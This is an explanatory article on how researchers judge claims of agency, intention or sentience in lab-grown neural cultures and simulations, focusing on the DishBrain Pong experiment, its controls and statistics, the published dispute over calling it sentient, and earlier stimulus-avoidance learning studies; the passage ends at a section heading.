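# Criteria for Attributing Agency, Sentience or Intention to Neural Cultures and Simulations

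## Neural cultures, simulations and the words applied to them

A neural culture is a population of living neurons that grows outside a body, usually as a flat layer in a dish. Biologists have long used such cultures to study how nerve cells survive, connect and fire. Since the late 1990s some have also stimulated them through electrodes and looked for lasting changes in their activity. A few groups have linked cultures to simple computer games, reported that the cells learned, and called the behaviour intelligent or sentient. Others have simulated these cultures on computers and used the simulations to define sentient and intentional behaviour. Whether such descriptions are justified depends on both what the experiments found and what the words mean, and researchers in this field use several of the key words in more than one way.

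### Growing a culture and connecting it

The older method takes neurons from the brains of rodent embryos. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists its drawbacks: the cultures last weeks or at best months, each batch requires killing animals, and the cells differ from human ones. The newer method starts from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells, often from blood or skin, that biologists have returned to a state from which they can become almost any tissue. Biologists can then use a timed sequence of chemical signals to guide these cells through the stages of normal brain development, or add extra copies of certain genes to turn them directly into one kind of neuron. The second technique is faster but produces almost entirely one cell type, and some patterns of activity may arise only where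 several types interact.

The floor of the dish is a microelectrode array, a chip covered with tiny electrical contacts. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that played Pong. Its chip had about 26,000 platinum electrodes on eight square millimetres, under roughly a million cells. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly, and a nearby electrode registers the change as a "spike". The chip could read 1,024 electrodes at once, 20,000 times a second. It stimulated the cells by sending a short pulse of voltage through an electrode, first positive and then negative. The researchers could control only eight stimulation sites independently, and they could not choose which part of a neuron a pulse would reach.

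Stimulation also contaminates recording. A pulse shows up on neighbouring electrodes and can be mistaken for a spike, so the software has to ignore the readings around each pulse. The DishBrain team's first filter let some pulses through, and they replaced it. Without a good filter, a chip with no living cells on it can seem to respond.

An organoid is a three-dimensional tissue that stem cells form largely by organising themselves, and a brain organoid reproduces some features of a developing brain. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest as about the size of a little fingernail, with tens of millions of neurons, compared with 86 billion in an adult human brain. Current organoids have no cerebellum, no hippocampus and no two-sided cortex with distinct lobes, and most have no blood vessels, which limits their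 growth. Biologists can guide an organoid towards a single brain region, let several regions develop unguided, or fuse guided organoids into an "assembloid".

A flat culture has none of this anatomy, but an array can reach its neurons much more easily than those of an organoid, because a flat chip touches only the organoid's outer surface. Some writers use the same word for both. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) treats DishBrain as an example of organoid research, although its neurons lay in a single layer. Arguments based on the structures that an organoid develops do not apply to a layer without them.

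### Open and closed loops

In an open loop, researchers stimulate the culture and record its activity, which does not affect what they send next. Reservoir computing works this way. Researchers feed a signal into the culture, which transforms it in complicated ways, and then train an ordinary statistical model to sort the recorded responses into classes. The combined system may classify well, but the 2025 review by Kagan and colleagues points out that all the learning happens in the statistical model outside the dish.

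In a closed loop, the culture's activity changes the stimulation it receives next. DishBrain, for example, linked a culture to a simulated paddle that could move up or down to meet a ball. Every ten milliseconds, the software counted the spikes in two predefined regions of the array and moved the paddle up if the first region was more active or down if the second was. It then chose which of eight stimulation sites to pulse based on the ball's position relative to the paddle, pulsing faster as the ball came nearer. Since moving the paddle changed that relative position, the cells' firing helped to determine their next input. If the software had instead replayed the pulses from an earlier session, the loop would have been open, even if every pulse looked the same.

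A system can learn from the results of its actions only if it is in a closed loop, because in an open loop it cannot detect those results. But even a thermostat and a heater form a closed loop, and few people would say that they learn, let alone that they have purposes.

### Three things called simulation

In this literature, "simulation" refers to three different things, and a conclusion about one often has no bearing on the others.

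The first is a computer program that models how a culture behaves. It need not contain anything that corresponds to a particular cell. The 2025 review describes "mean-field" models, which replace thousands of neurons with the average activity of populations and so run several orders of magnitude faster. Such a model can fit the recordings closely, which is evidence that it describes the culture's activity well, but models with different inner workings may fit equally well.

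A second kind of simulation copies nervous tissue neuron by neuron. Birch's example is OpenWorm, a long-running project to emulate the nervous system of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has fewer than four hundred neurons. When researchers used one version to control a small robot, the robot's movements slightly resembled the worm's. This kind of simulation, unlike one based on population averages, raises the question of whether a sufficiently faithful copy would have whatever mental capacities the original has.

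The third case is living cells acting in a virtual world. In the Pong experiment, real neurons played with a simulated ball and paddle. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), cultures steered through a simulated six-by-six grid towards "food". A one-number "odor" signal encoded whether the scent was strongest to the left, in front, or to the right or behind, and the cells' firing selected a left turn, a right turn or a step forward. If such a culture did feel something, the feeling would occur in living tissue, so it would not show that software can feel.

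### Agency, intention and sentience

Agency is a system's capacity to act on its environment for its own goals or norms, where a norm is a standard by which things go well or badly for the system, such as staying alive. A falling rock changes its surroundings but has no goals or norms of its own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar serves its own survival, which is enough for agency on less demanding accounts. More demanding accounts also require the system to have some grasp of the goal or to be able to give it up.

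A system acts with an intention when it selects an action because it expects that action to bring about an outcome it aims for. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues give a more technical definition, which a computer program can satisfy: intentional behaviour is choosing actions that lead to a specified future state of the world, as the system models it.

Sentience, in the sense that matters for ethics, is the capacity for felt experience. Philosophers say there is "something it is like" to smell coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a ball in flight. Birch distinguishes a broad sense of the word, which covers any conscious experience, from a narrow one, which covers only experiences that feel good or bad. He adopts the narrow sense for policy, and he separates both senses from intelligence and from having a self that persists over time.

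A system can, at least in principle, have one of the three capacities without the others. A route planner finds the turns that lead to a specified destination, which comes close to intention in the technical sense, but the driver sets the destination and the device presumably feels nothing. The bacterium has a stake of its own but no model of the future, and Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, classes single-celled organisms as sensing but not sentient. Feeling without agency or intention may also be possible. Birch cites a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nerve nets had a contentless experience, something like the static on an untuned television.

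The capacities may still be connected in nature. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a framework for comparing minds in unusual bodies, treats sentience as fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity. Birch also leaves open that feeling might never occur without some degree of thought or selfhood. But anyone who infers "this culture feels" from "this culture pursues a goal" needs to supply and defend a further premise that connects the two.

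"Sentience" also has a second, much less demanding sense. Kagan and colleagues (2022) defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Birch agrees that the cultures are sentient in this sense but considers it trivial, because all living cells would probably qualify, including those of a brain-dead patient. Replying to other critics in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) explained that they meant the word to be deflationary. It belongs to a technical vocabulary in which "surprise" measures how improbable an input is, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "sentient behaviour" means choosing actions by their predicted sensory consequences, none of which implies feeling. Other uses fall between the two senses. *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, for example,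 defines sentience as a capacity to perceive stimuli and form feelings, but treats it as only the biological basis for conscious experience.

*Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) proposes that authors state whether they use a term empirically, for something measurable, or in a "nominally qualitative" way, for a subjective perspective. Its example of an empirical term is learning, because changes in behaviour reveal it. Its example of a qualitative term is phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, because it has no robust measure. By that test, an experiment can establish sentience in the thin sense of responsiveness, but it cannot, for now, establish whether a system feels anything.

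### Kinds of criterion

A behavioural criterion concerns what a system does. For instance, if an injured animal learns to give itself painkillers, that is some evidence the injury hurts. A structural criterion concerns what the system is made of and how its parts are organised, such as whether it has a working brainstem, the stalk at the base of the brain that regulates arousal.

Criteria of both sorts also differ in logical strength:

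- **A necessary condition** is one that every system with the capacity must meet. Failing it rules the capacity out, and meeting it proves nothing. According to Birch, all reasonable scientific views agree that a human brain cannot be sentient without a functioning midbrain, the top of the brainstem. That agreement concerns human brains, and it does not settle what an octopus or a chip would need.
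- **A sufficient condition** settles the matter when a system meets it and says nothing when a system fails it. Birch proposes that an organoid with a functioning brainstem that produces sleep-wake cycles is a "sentience candidate". The condition is sufficient for candidature, meaning a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. It is not sufficient for sentience.
- **A marker** is an observable feature that raises the probability of the capacity without proving it. Painkiller-seeking is a marker of pain.

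How far a marker should move anyone's opinion follows from Bayes' theorem. Write S for "the system is sentient" and M for "the system shows the marker". Then:

odds of S given M = prior odds of S × P(M | S) / P(M | not S)

Suppose someone puts the odds that a system is sentient at 1 to 99, then observes a marker that is ten times as common in sentient systems as in others. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. If the marker is equally common in both, observing it does not change the odds. Many disputes about neural cultures are about how much more common a marker is in sentient systems. Learning, for example, is evidence of sentience only to the extent that non-sentient systems learn less readily.

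### Why minimal systems are hard cases

With animals and people there is some basis for estimating the ratio. With a million neurons on a chip there is very little.

A neural culture cannot report what, if anything, it feels. Birch recounts the case of Kate Bainbridge, who lay unresponsive for about five months after a brain inflammation while her clinicians presumed her unconscious. Once she could communicate again, by keyboard, she corrected their mistake by describing the pain and fear she had felt. No culture will ever be able to correct researchers in this way, so they have no set of cultures known to feel, or known not to feel, against which to check a proposed marker.

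A neural culture also has no natural repertoire of behaviour. Someone who studies rats knows how a healthy rat feeds, explores and guards a wound, and can recognise when a rat behaves abnormally. Cortical neurons evolved as parts of animals, so a layer of them in a dish has no ancestral way of life to serve as a baseline. Birch notes that a typical organoid, cut off from senses and muscles, is unlikely to show any of the behavioural markers that researchers use for animals, so the lack of these markers is weak evidence that it isn't sentient.

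The third difficulty, peculiar to these experiments, is that the experimenter decides what the outputs mean. The neurons in the Pong experiment received electrical pulses, not a picture of a game. According to Scientific American, the researchers turned the signals into a visual display afterwards, and a sceptical commentary at The NESS (2022) observed that one could draw the same inputs and outputs as Pong or "probably in hundreds of other ways". The researchers chose which region meant "up". If they had swapped the labels, the same spikes would have sent the paddle away from the ball. They also weighted the activity of each region towards a common target, because otherwise a culture with uneven activity drove the paddle steadily in one direction.

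In the grid-world study the designers' share is larger still. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 ways of encoding the task as stimulation, shortlisted 64, tested each shortlisted encoding four more times and kept 12. The repetition gives some protection against lucky runs, but the designers still set the standard of success. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this when they define reinforcing feedback as encouraging outcomes that are favourable "from the perspective of the designer".

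Once the experimenters have fixed the mapping, it is a fact about the tissue, not just a matter of interpretation, whether the cells' activity shifts to score better under it and whether the shift disappears when they open the loop. Such facts can support a claim of learning. They do not establish that the goal belongs to the culture, as agency requires, and the DishBrain paper itself uses the phrase "externally defined goal-directed behavior".

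## The Pong experiment with living neurons and the dispute over calling it sentient

The DishBrain experiment tested whether a culture's firing would change so that the paddle met the ball more often, and whether the change depended on the feedback after a hit or a miss. Kagan and colleagues concluded that the cultures had learned and had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". The first conclusion depends on controls and statistics, but the second depends largely on what the researchers meant by "sentient", and most of the public argument has been about that word.

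### How the game reached the cells

The eight stimulating electrodes lay in a "sensory" area of the chip, and their pulse rate rose from 4 a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle's side. The team kept the pulses weak, at 75 millivolts, to avoid forcing cells to fire.

The "up" and "down" regions consisted of four separate patches elsewhere on the chip. The team chose this split layout after a problem in a pilot study, in which an algorithm switched among six layouts between rallies and favoured whichever had produced more returns. On chips that held only liquid, it should have chosen each layout about 17 per cent of the time, but it chose the simplest one, in which activity on one side moved the paddle to that side, 22 per cent of the time. This led the team to find and replace the leaky filter. They kept a split layout, which breaks the direct link between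 where a pulse enters and which way the paddle moves.

When the paddle met the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second, and play continued. When it missed, the cells received 150-millivolt pulses for four seconds, averaging five a second, at random times and from random electrodes among the eight. After a pause of about four seconds, a new ball set off in a random direction. Drawing on the free energy principle, the team hypothesized that the cells would change their activity to avoid the unpredictable input. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom*, a commentary on a later demonstration, describes the random pulses as "a sort of punishment", though whether reward and punishment are the right terms is a separate question.

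### Hits and misses in 399 sessions

Each session lasted twenty minutes, and Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss. They compared mouse and human cultures with three controls. The first used chips that held only the liquid growth medium, to detect any leakage of pulses into the recording. In the second, called "rest" sessions, living cultures moved the paddle without receiving any stimulation, which gave a baseline score for their spontaneous activity. The third was a simulation in which random noise drove the paddle.

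| Group | Sessions | Independent units | Hits per miss, first 5 minutes | Hits per miss, last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | 0.674 | 1.129 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | 0.780 | 1.020 |
| Medium only | 80 | 6 chips | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| Rest | 42 | 20 cultures | 0.765 | 0.815 |
| Simulated noise | 38 | 3 random seeds | 0.832 | 0.801 |

Only the two groups of stimulated neurons improved significantly, with p-values of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the human cultures and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the mouse cultures. But a p-value shrinks as the number of sessions grows, so it is a poor measure of how well the cultures played.

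By that measure the effect is modest. A chip with no cells scores almost one hit per miss, since a drifting paddle will sometimes meet the ball. In the last fifteen minutes, human cultures beat the empty chips by 0.26 hits per rally, or about one extra hit every four rallies, and mouse cultures beat them by 0.15, or about one every seven. Hedges' g, the difference between averages divided by the typical spread between sessions, was 0.83 for human cultures against empty chips and 0.55 for mouse cultures. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human-culture session would beat a randomly chosen empty-chip session about 72 per cent of the time, and a mouse-culture session would do so about 65 per cent of the time. Against the simulated noise, g was much larger, at 1.68 for human cultures and 1.30 for mouse cultures, but that control cannot detect leaking pulses, so the empty chips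 are the more demanding comparison.

Other measures of play gave more mixed results. Kagan and colleagues used "ace" to mean a rally in which the paddle misses the first ball. Human cultures reduced their aces from 54.5 to 48.2 per cent of rallies, significantly below the empty chips' 53.0 per cent. Mouse cultures finished at 49.9 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the empty chips. Mouse cultures had rallies of more than three hits 12.2 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the empty chips at 9.3 per cent. Human cultures had them 10.6 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from the empty chips (p = 0.48).

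The paper is inconsistent about some of these results. According to one figure legend, the human cultures produced significantly more long rallies than every control group, but according to the main text and the supplementary table, they beat only the simulated noise. The text also describes human cultures as starting significantly worse than mouse cultures, but the table gives p = 0.08. These inconsistencies do not affect the main finding on rally length, but they do affect the secondary claim that human neurons process information better than mouse neurons. That claim already rested on a small difference (g = 0.36, p = 0.046) between cultures that the team had prepared in different ways.

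Kagan and colleagues also checked some trivial explanations for the cultures' performance. One was that a paddle that moves more meets more balls, but the noise-driven paddle moved 1.5 times as far as the human cultures' paddle and did no better than the other controls. Another was that a culture kept the paddle in one corner and benefited from balls that happened to go there. Sessions with many aces could then also have many long rallies, but in the data, sessions with more aces had fewer long rallies.

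### Changing the feedback

In another 486 sessions, the team kept the game the same but varied what followed a hit or a miss. The "stimulus" condition used the feedback already described. In the "silent" condition, a miss led to a period without stimulation and then a new ball, and a hit brought no special pulse. In the "no-feedback" condition, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, so neither hits nor misses had any special consequence. Each culture played three sessions a day for three days, and the team expressed each culture's score as a percentage change from matched rest sessions.

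In the last fifteen minutes, the average rally was longer than at rest by 43 per cent with stimulus feedback, 21 per cent with silent feedback and 8 per cent with no feedback. Relative to the spread, the gap between stimulus and no feedback was large (g = 0.85) and the gap between stimulus and silent feedback was smaller (g = 0.40). Only the stimulus group improved significantly within sessions. The three groups did not differ significantly in the first five minutes, which suggests that they started level and diverged during play.

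The percentages should be compared with the scores of chips without neurons, not with zero. In a related comparison, Kagan and colleagues tested chips carrying human embryonic kidney cells, which are alive but electrically inactive. These scored 19 per cent above their rest sessions, and chips with medium alone scored 14 per cent above theirs, against 45 per cent for neurons. A chip with no cells cannot learn, so the 14 per cent must have another source. Part of it may be an artefact of averaging ratios. If one session goes from 0.8 at rest to 1.2 in play and another from 1.2 to 0.8, the overall mean is unchanged, but the average of +50 and −33 per cent is +8 per cent. Some leakage of pulses may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the neurons' real advantage was nearer 25 to 30 percentage points than 45. Cultures given silent feedback reached 21 per cent, barely more than the kidney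 cells, so the evidence that a culture can learn from silence alone is weak.

Kagan and colleagues call the no-feedback condition "open-loop", which isn't quite right in the usual sense of the term, because the cultures still received the signal for the ball's position relative to the paddle. A culture that moved the paddle would therefore still have changed its next input. The condition removed the consequences of hitting and missing, and the comparison shows that those consequences mattered, but not how a culture would play if it had no influence over its stimulation.

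### Whether the cultures learned

At the start of a session, the human cultures played worse than chips with no cells. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells were controlling the paddle badly at first, or perhaps exploring. A more mundane possibility is that the onset of stimulation set off bursts of firing that moved the paddle erratically, and that the bursts faded as the cells adapted to the pulses. This fading could bring a culture back up to the level of an empty chip, and the rise to that level makes up between two fifths and half of the human cultures' improvement. Fading alone would not explain why both human and mouse cultures went on to outperform the empty chips. The case for learning therefore depends on the margin above the empty chips, and the steep rise from a poor start makes that case look stronger than it is.

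How secure that margin is depends on what counts as one observation. The main statistical test has 394 degrees of freedom, which is 399 sessions minus five groups, so the analysis treats every session as independent. But the 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures, and two sessions with the same culture probably resemble each other more than two sessions with different ones. A standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

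n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of sessions, m is the number per culture and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same culture. With ρ = 0.2, the 138 human sessions carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. If the same correlation held in the other groups, the t-value for human cultures against empty chips would fall from 5.9 to about 3.2, which would probably still pass a test that corrects for comparing five groups. The mouse cultures' value would fall from 3.7 to about 2, which would not. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but some correlation is likely, and the published p-values make no allowance for it.

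The team did not randomise the experiments, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running. Kagan and colleagues argue that neither randomisation nor blinding was necessary because the set-up was free of experimenter bias, and they concealed the conditions where possible before the final analysis. Automated scoring removes one source of bias, but it does not ensure that the healthiest cultures were evenly spread across conditions. An uneven spread could have influenced the results because the quality of a culture strongly affected its play, and cultures with markedly lopsided activity never outperformed the controls. The team left out only four chips, all from the first experiments, before they had set up the data recording, so they did not obtain the result by discarding failures.

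The improvement also did not last between sessions. Rally length did not differ significantly across three days of testing (p = 0.96), and Kagan and colleagues write that cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session". They attribute this to cortical neurons not being specialised for long-term memory. They may be right, but temporary changes in how readily cells fire, or in how strongly their connections transmit, would also disappear between sessions. An animal that had to relearn a task every day would still have learned something each time, but psychologists would want to rule out such temporary changes before calling it learning.

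Recordings from the cultures are consistent with learning but do not establish it. During play, activity in the sensory area correlated more strongly with activity in the motor areas than at rest, and the "up" and "down" motor regions more often fired separately, as good play requires. The overall firing rate stayed flat, so these differences did not come from a general rise in activity. But the cells received pulses only during play, and pulses alone could strengthen such correlations. Changes within a session are better evidence, but the clearest one was small. The correlation between the two motor regions fell over the first five minutes, and the passage of time accounted for only about 1 per cent of its variation.

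The team also measured entropy, meaning how unpredictable the cells' firing was from moment to moment. Random pulses after a miss raised it, as the team had predicted. Silence after a miss raised it even further, but cultures given silence improved less. If the cells were learning to avoid whatever made their own activity unpredictable, those cultures should have improved more. Kagan and colleagues accept that unpredictability in the stimulation does not correspond exactly to unpredictability in the cells' response, and call these results supportive but "not conclusive".

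The equipment could not run the most informative control, a "yoked" design in which one culture plays while a second receives an exact copy of its pulses. Both cultures get identical stimulation, but only the first can affect it. If the firing of both changed in the same way, the change would be a reaction to the pulses, but if only the first culture's firing changed, that culture must have been sensitive to the results of its own activity. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics of the stimulation differed between their conditions and recommend decoupled stimulation for future work. Without a yoked control, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that feedback tied to hits and misses makes cultures play somewhat better within a session, but it does not show whether they improve by connecting their activity with its results.

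### What the definition of sentience excludes

Kagan and colleagues took the phrase "responsive to sensory impressions" from Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, an essay that looks in physics and information theory for a foundation for the distinction between mind and matter. Its central notion is the Markov blanket, a set of states that stands between the inside of a system and the outside. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

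p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Once the state of a Markov blanket is known, further information about the outside adds nothing to what can be inferred about the inside. A cell membrane is a common example of such a blanket. Friston and colleagues hold that every system with one has properties relevant to understanding mind and consciousness. According to the 2021 review *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, having a blanket is enough for sentience in this "weak sense". This definition excludes very little, because anything with a suitable boundary satisfies it.

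The DishBrain version is narrower because it adds "through adaptive internal processes". This excludes a stone that warms in the sun, which responds to its surroundings without adapting. If "adaptive" means that experience changes how a device responds, it also excludes an ordinary thermostat, but not one that learns a household's habits. On Birch's reading, all living cells qualify too, which would include the kidney cells used as the experiment's control.

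Kagan told reporters that the team "could find no better term" than "sentient" for a device that takes in information, processes it and responds in real time. *Brain Cells, Slime Mould, and Sentience Semantics*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, points out that this description also fits many AI systems and slime mould. A slime mould is a single cell without a brain, but when researchers arranged food in the pattern of large urban areas, it grew a network much like the real transport links. Even so, people do not usually worry about a slime mould's feelings.

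A neuron changes its response after repeated pulses even when it is not connected to a game. The DishBrain cultures would therefore have met this definition of sentience before they played any Pong, and cultures without feedback would have met it as fully as those that improved. Under this definition, the experiment was almost certain to find sentience, so that result adds nothing to the finding that the cultures learned.

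Elsewhere in the paper, Kagan and colleagues set a more demanding standard. For "sentient behavior", they write, a system must learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world, and must also infer from its senses when to act and what its actions will bring about. That would exclude simple devices such as a self-adjusting thermostat, unless they can predict the effects of their actions. It would also exclude a culture that merely gets used to pulses. An experiment could fail to meet this standard, but there is little evidence that the cultures meet the second requirement. In the caption to one supplementary video, Kagan and colleagues point out how often the paddle moves to where the ball will end up before the ball has bounced off the far wall. A single video isn't useful evidence of anticipation, but a count of such movements would have been if compared with the same count for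 a noise-driven paddle. They list the behaviour of cultures "with a generative model", meaning a model of how hidden causes produce a system's inputs, among the things still to explore. Later simulations of the experiment address that question.

In *Could all life be sentient* (2022), the philosopher Evan Thompson notes that nineteenth-century physiologists sometimes used "sentience" in this thin sense, to mean responsiveness to stimuli, citing Michael Foster's *A Textbook of Physiology* as an example. Thompson asks whether all organisms can feel, and he defines the word first because the older usage could mislead his readers. Kagan and colleagues also defined the word, but they used it in their title without the definition.

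### The letter and the reply

In March 2023 *Neuron* published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter by thirty researchers, most of them neuroscientists. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) described both enthusiastic press coverage of the DishBrain paper and a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community", which they argued was legitimate. They criticised the paper's central claim that a single layer of cortical neurons can organise itself to display intelligent and sentient behaviour. Ilya Monosov of Washington University in St. Louis and Emmanuel Procyk of the University of Lyon wrote the text, and the others commented on drafts and signed it.

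Kagan and colleagues replied in the same issue, denying that they had oversold the work to create a media buzz. They wrote that their deflationary use of "sentient" followed recent literature on the free energy principle. They also said they had circulated the press release to experienced science reporters and had promised no treatments or cures. Monash University's announcement, *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, quotes Kagan in milder terms, saying the cells' activity leads to "something that resembles intelligence".

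The history of the paper fits this account only in part. The 2021 preprint already had "exhibit sentience" in its title. In its abstract, Kagan and colleagues described a system that "exhibits natural intelligence" and a theory that had been "previously untestable". Both phrases were gone from the abstract a year later. They say that comments on the preprint also led them to include a clear definition of sentience in the final version. The revisions made the claims more careful, as peer review should. But if the clear definition came only with revision, readers of the preprint had little reason to read "sentience" in a specialised sense. Two of the authors also worked for Cortical Labs, a start-up with an interest in related patents, as the preprint discloses. This helps to explain why critics suspected that they chose the word for publicity, but it doesn't show that they did.

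Kagan and colleagues answered the objection that their terms were "unsupported" by saying that other scholars had catalogued at least 71 definitions of intelligence and that their own usage agreed with many of them. With so many definitions, it is easy to agree with some. They also cited *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, in which researchers had found their formal definitions useful. But that paper counts forming feelings as part of sentience. If scientists who welcome the term give it a richer meaning than Kagan and colleagues intended, the technical sense is not well enough established to protect readers from misunderstanding.

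The two sides agreed on some points. Kagan and colleagues conceded that they had left out earlier studies that the letter identified, and said they had lacked space. The omission bears on their claim to be the first to establish adaptive, goal-directed behaviour in a dish. They did cite a 2008 study by Bakkum, Chao and Potter whose title already refers to "a goal-directed learning task". Kagan and colleagues also agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate, and denied having implied that cultures could completely replace research on animals. They reported that a sentiment analysis had classed fewer than 9 per cent of public responses as negative. This is compatible with the letter's report of widespread disapproval among scientists, because scientists make up a small part of the story's audience.

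The reply also proposed that, in the short term, papers in this field include glossaries and journals make room for them. In the longer term, it proposed that researchers agree on standard definitions, and the authors invited others, including their critics, to help write them. A glossary would help anyone who reads the paper but would do little for people who see only a headline. For them, the simplest remedy is to keep contested words out of titles or to qualify them there, for example as "sentience (responsiveness to stimuli)".

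Under the 2024 nomenclature proposal, authors mark each term as empirical or qualitative. The DishBrain team would therefore have had to choose between the two readings of "exhibit sentience", which a glossary would not necessarily require. The proposal does not settle whether "sentience" is a good name for responsiveness. A group of scientists cannot settle that alone, because philosophers, lawyers and the public also use the word.

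### Disputes about words and disputes about evidence

Some of the disagreements would remain even if everyone had complete recordings from every culture and accepted the same analysis of them. The dispute over "sentient" in the thin sense would remain in full, since nobody doubts that neurons respond to stimulation, and so would much of the dispute over "intelligent". In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work "robustly conducted" but found the results unsurprising, because networks in the brain learn by changing their activity in response to input. She described what the cultures did as "simple" circuit responses, while Kagan and colleagues wrote of "synthetic biological intelligence", but the two descriptions could both fit the same events in the dish.

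Good enough recordings would settle other disagreements, such as whether the improvement over the empty chips holds up when the data are analyzed by culture, and whether it depends on the culture's control over its own input. A yoked control would address the second question. So would a reversal test, in which the experimenters swap the "up" and "down" regions halfway through a session. After the swap, a culture that had adapted to the consequences of its firing should play badly for a while and then recover. A culture that had scored well only because its wiring happened to match the layout should keep playing badly. Evidence could also settle whether human neurons outperform mouse neurons and whether no earlier culture had shown goal-directed learning, but this study does not strongly support either claim.

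The term "goal-directed" belongs partly in each group. Recordings could show that a culture reliably moves towards states in which the paddle meets the ball and returns to them after a disturbance, but not whether the goal is the culture's own.

Calling the network sentient also has consequences outside the laboratory. As the Oxford Uehiro Centre post notes, Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 protects vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and lobsters because they may suffer. Readers who know the word from that law will take the DishBrain paper's title as a claim about suffering. According to the post, there is no reason to think that the network enjoyed playing Pong. However, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that, on the neuroscientific assumptions of DishBrain's creators, its design may risk producing artificial suffering. Clearer definitions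 and better-controlled Pong experiments would not resolve that concern, because it is about whether the tissue feels anything when it receives the random pulses.

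## Learning without reward in neural cultures

Two decades before DishBrain, researchers trained neural cultures without anything that would reward an animal. They used electrical pulses, and the cultures' firing changed in ways that made the pulses stop. Learning alone doesn't establish agency, although a system that changes its behaviour to get rid of something may seem to have a goal of its own. *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* loosely defines learning as changing behaviour to become more successful at a preset task in a fixed environment, and a culture can meet that definition when somebody else has set the task.

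### Turning off the stimulus

In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom stimulated one spot in cultures of 10,000 to 50,000 rat cortical neurons with slow, regular pulses. They monitored a second spot that at first rarely fired about 50 milliseconds after a pulse. Once it fired at that delay, they stopped the stimulation, waited and started again. Over repeated cycles, the response came sooner after stimulation resumed. In a harder version, a third spot also had to stay quiet. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2017) reports that all the cultures learned the simple task but only half learned the harder one.

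Marom's explanation, the "stimulus regulation principle", is that stimulation moves the network through different patterns of connection, and removing the stimulation leaves the latest pattern in place. The network stops changing when it succeeds, much as someone trying keys at random stops when the door opens, and nothing strengthens the successful pattern. Sinapayen and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why training takes several cycles. If the good pattern survives the pause, the culture should respond at once in the next cycle, and if renewed stimulation destroys it, the culture should never improve.

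Other groups found the result hard to repeat. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010), in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, attempted the protocol 16 times and completed it 10 times. They found no suitable recording site in three cultures and stopped three experiments early. In each cycle, they counted how many pulses a culture needed before it had responded to two of the last ten pulses. In three of the ten completed experiments, the count soon settled at a low level. In five it fell, rose again around the twentieth cycle and then settled, and in two it fluctuated without a trend. Shahaf and Marom had published only the first ten to twelve cycles, too few to show the later rise.

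The criterion was also easy to meet by chance. The team chose recording sites that initially responded to about one pulse in ten. If such a site never changed, and its responses were independent, it would respond to at least two of any ten pulses 26 per cent of the time. Reaching the criterion therefore doesn't show that a culture learned, and a single culture's learning curve will be noisy. The evidence for learning is the average decline in the curves over all ten experiments, which was statistically significant.

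Le Feber and colleagues also measured how much the connections inferred from spontaneous firing had changed after about five hours. Their index multiplies the fraction of connections that changed by the average size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. It was 0.43 after training, 0.20 after stimulation at random sites and 0.10 after no stimulation. This suggests that tying the pulses to the culture's responses increased their effect. But the training pulses all went through one electrode, which the team had picked because stimulating it set off bursts across the whole network, so the two kinds of stimulation differed in location as well as timing.

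Bakkum, Chao and Potter ran a stronger test of timing in 2008. Their work was part of research on "animats", simulated animals controlled by a culture. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this research to a 1997 proposal by Potter's group. The team set a target for the culture's activity, and software tried out patterned training stimuli, favouring those that had brought the activity closer to the target. The cultures reached the targets within tens of minutes and needed fewer and fewer training stimuli to do so. When the team later replayed a training sequence to the same culture without regard to its activity, it did not produce the change. The replay is close to the yoked control that DishBrain lacked, but not equivalent, because the culture had already changed by then. It is still good evidence that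 the stimuli worked only when they depended on the cells' activity.

### How a synapse could learn to stop a stimulus

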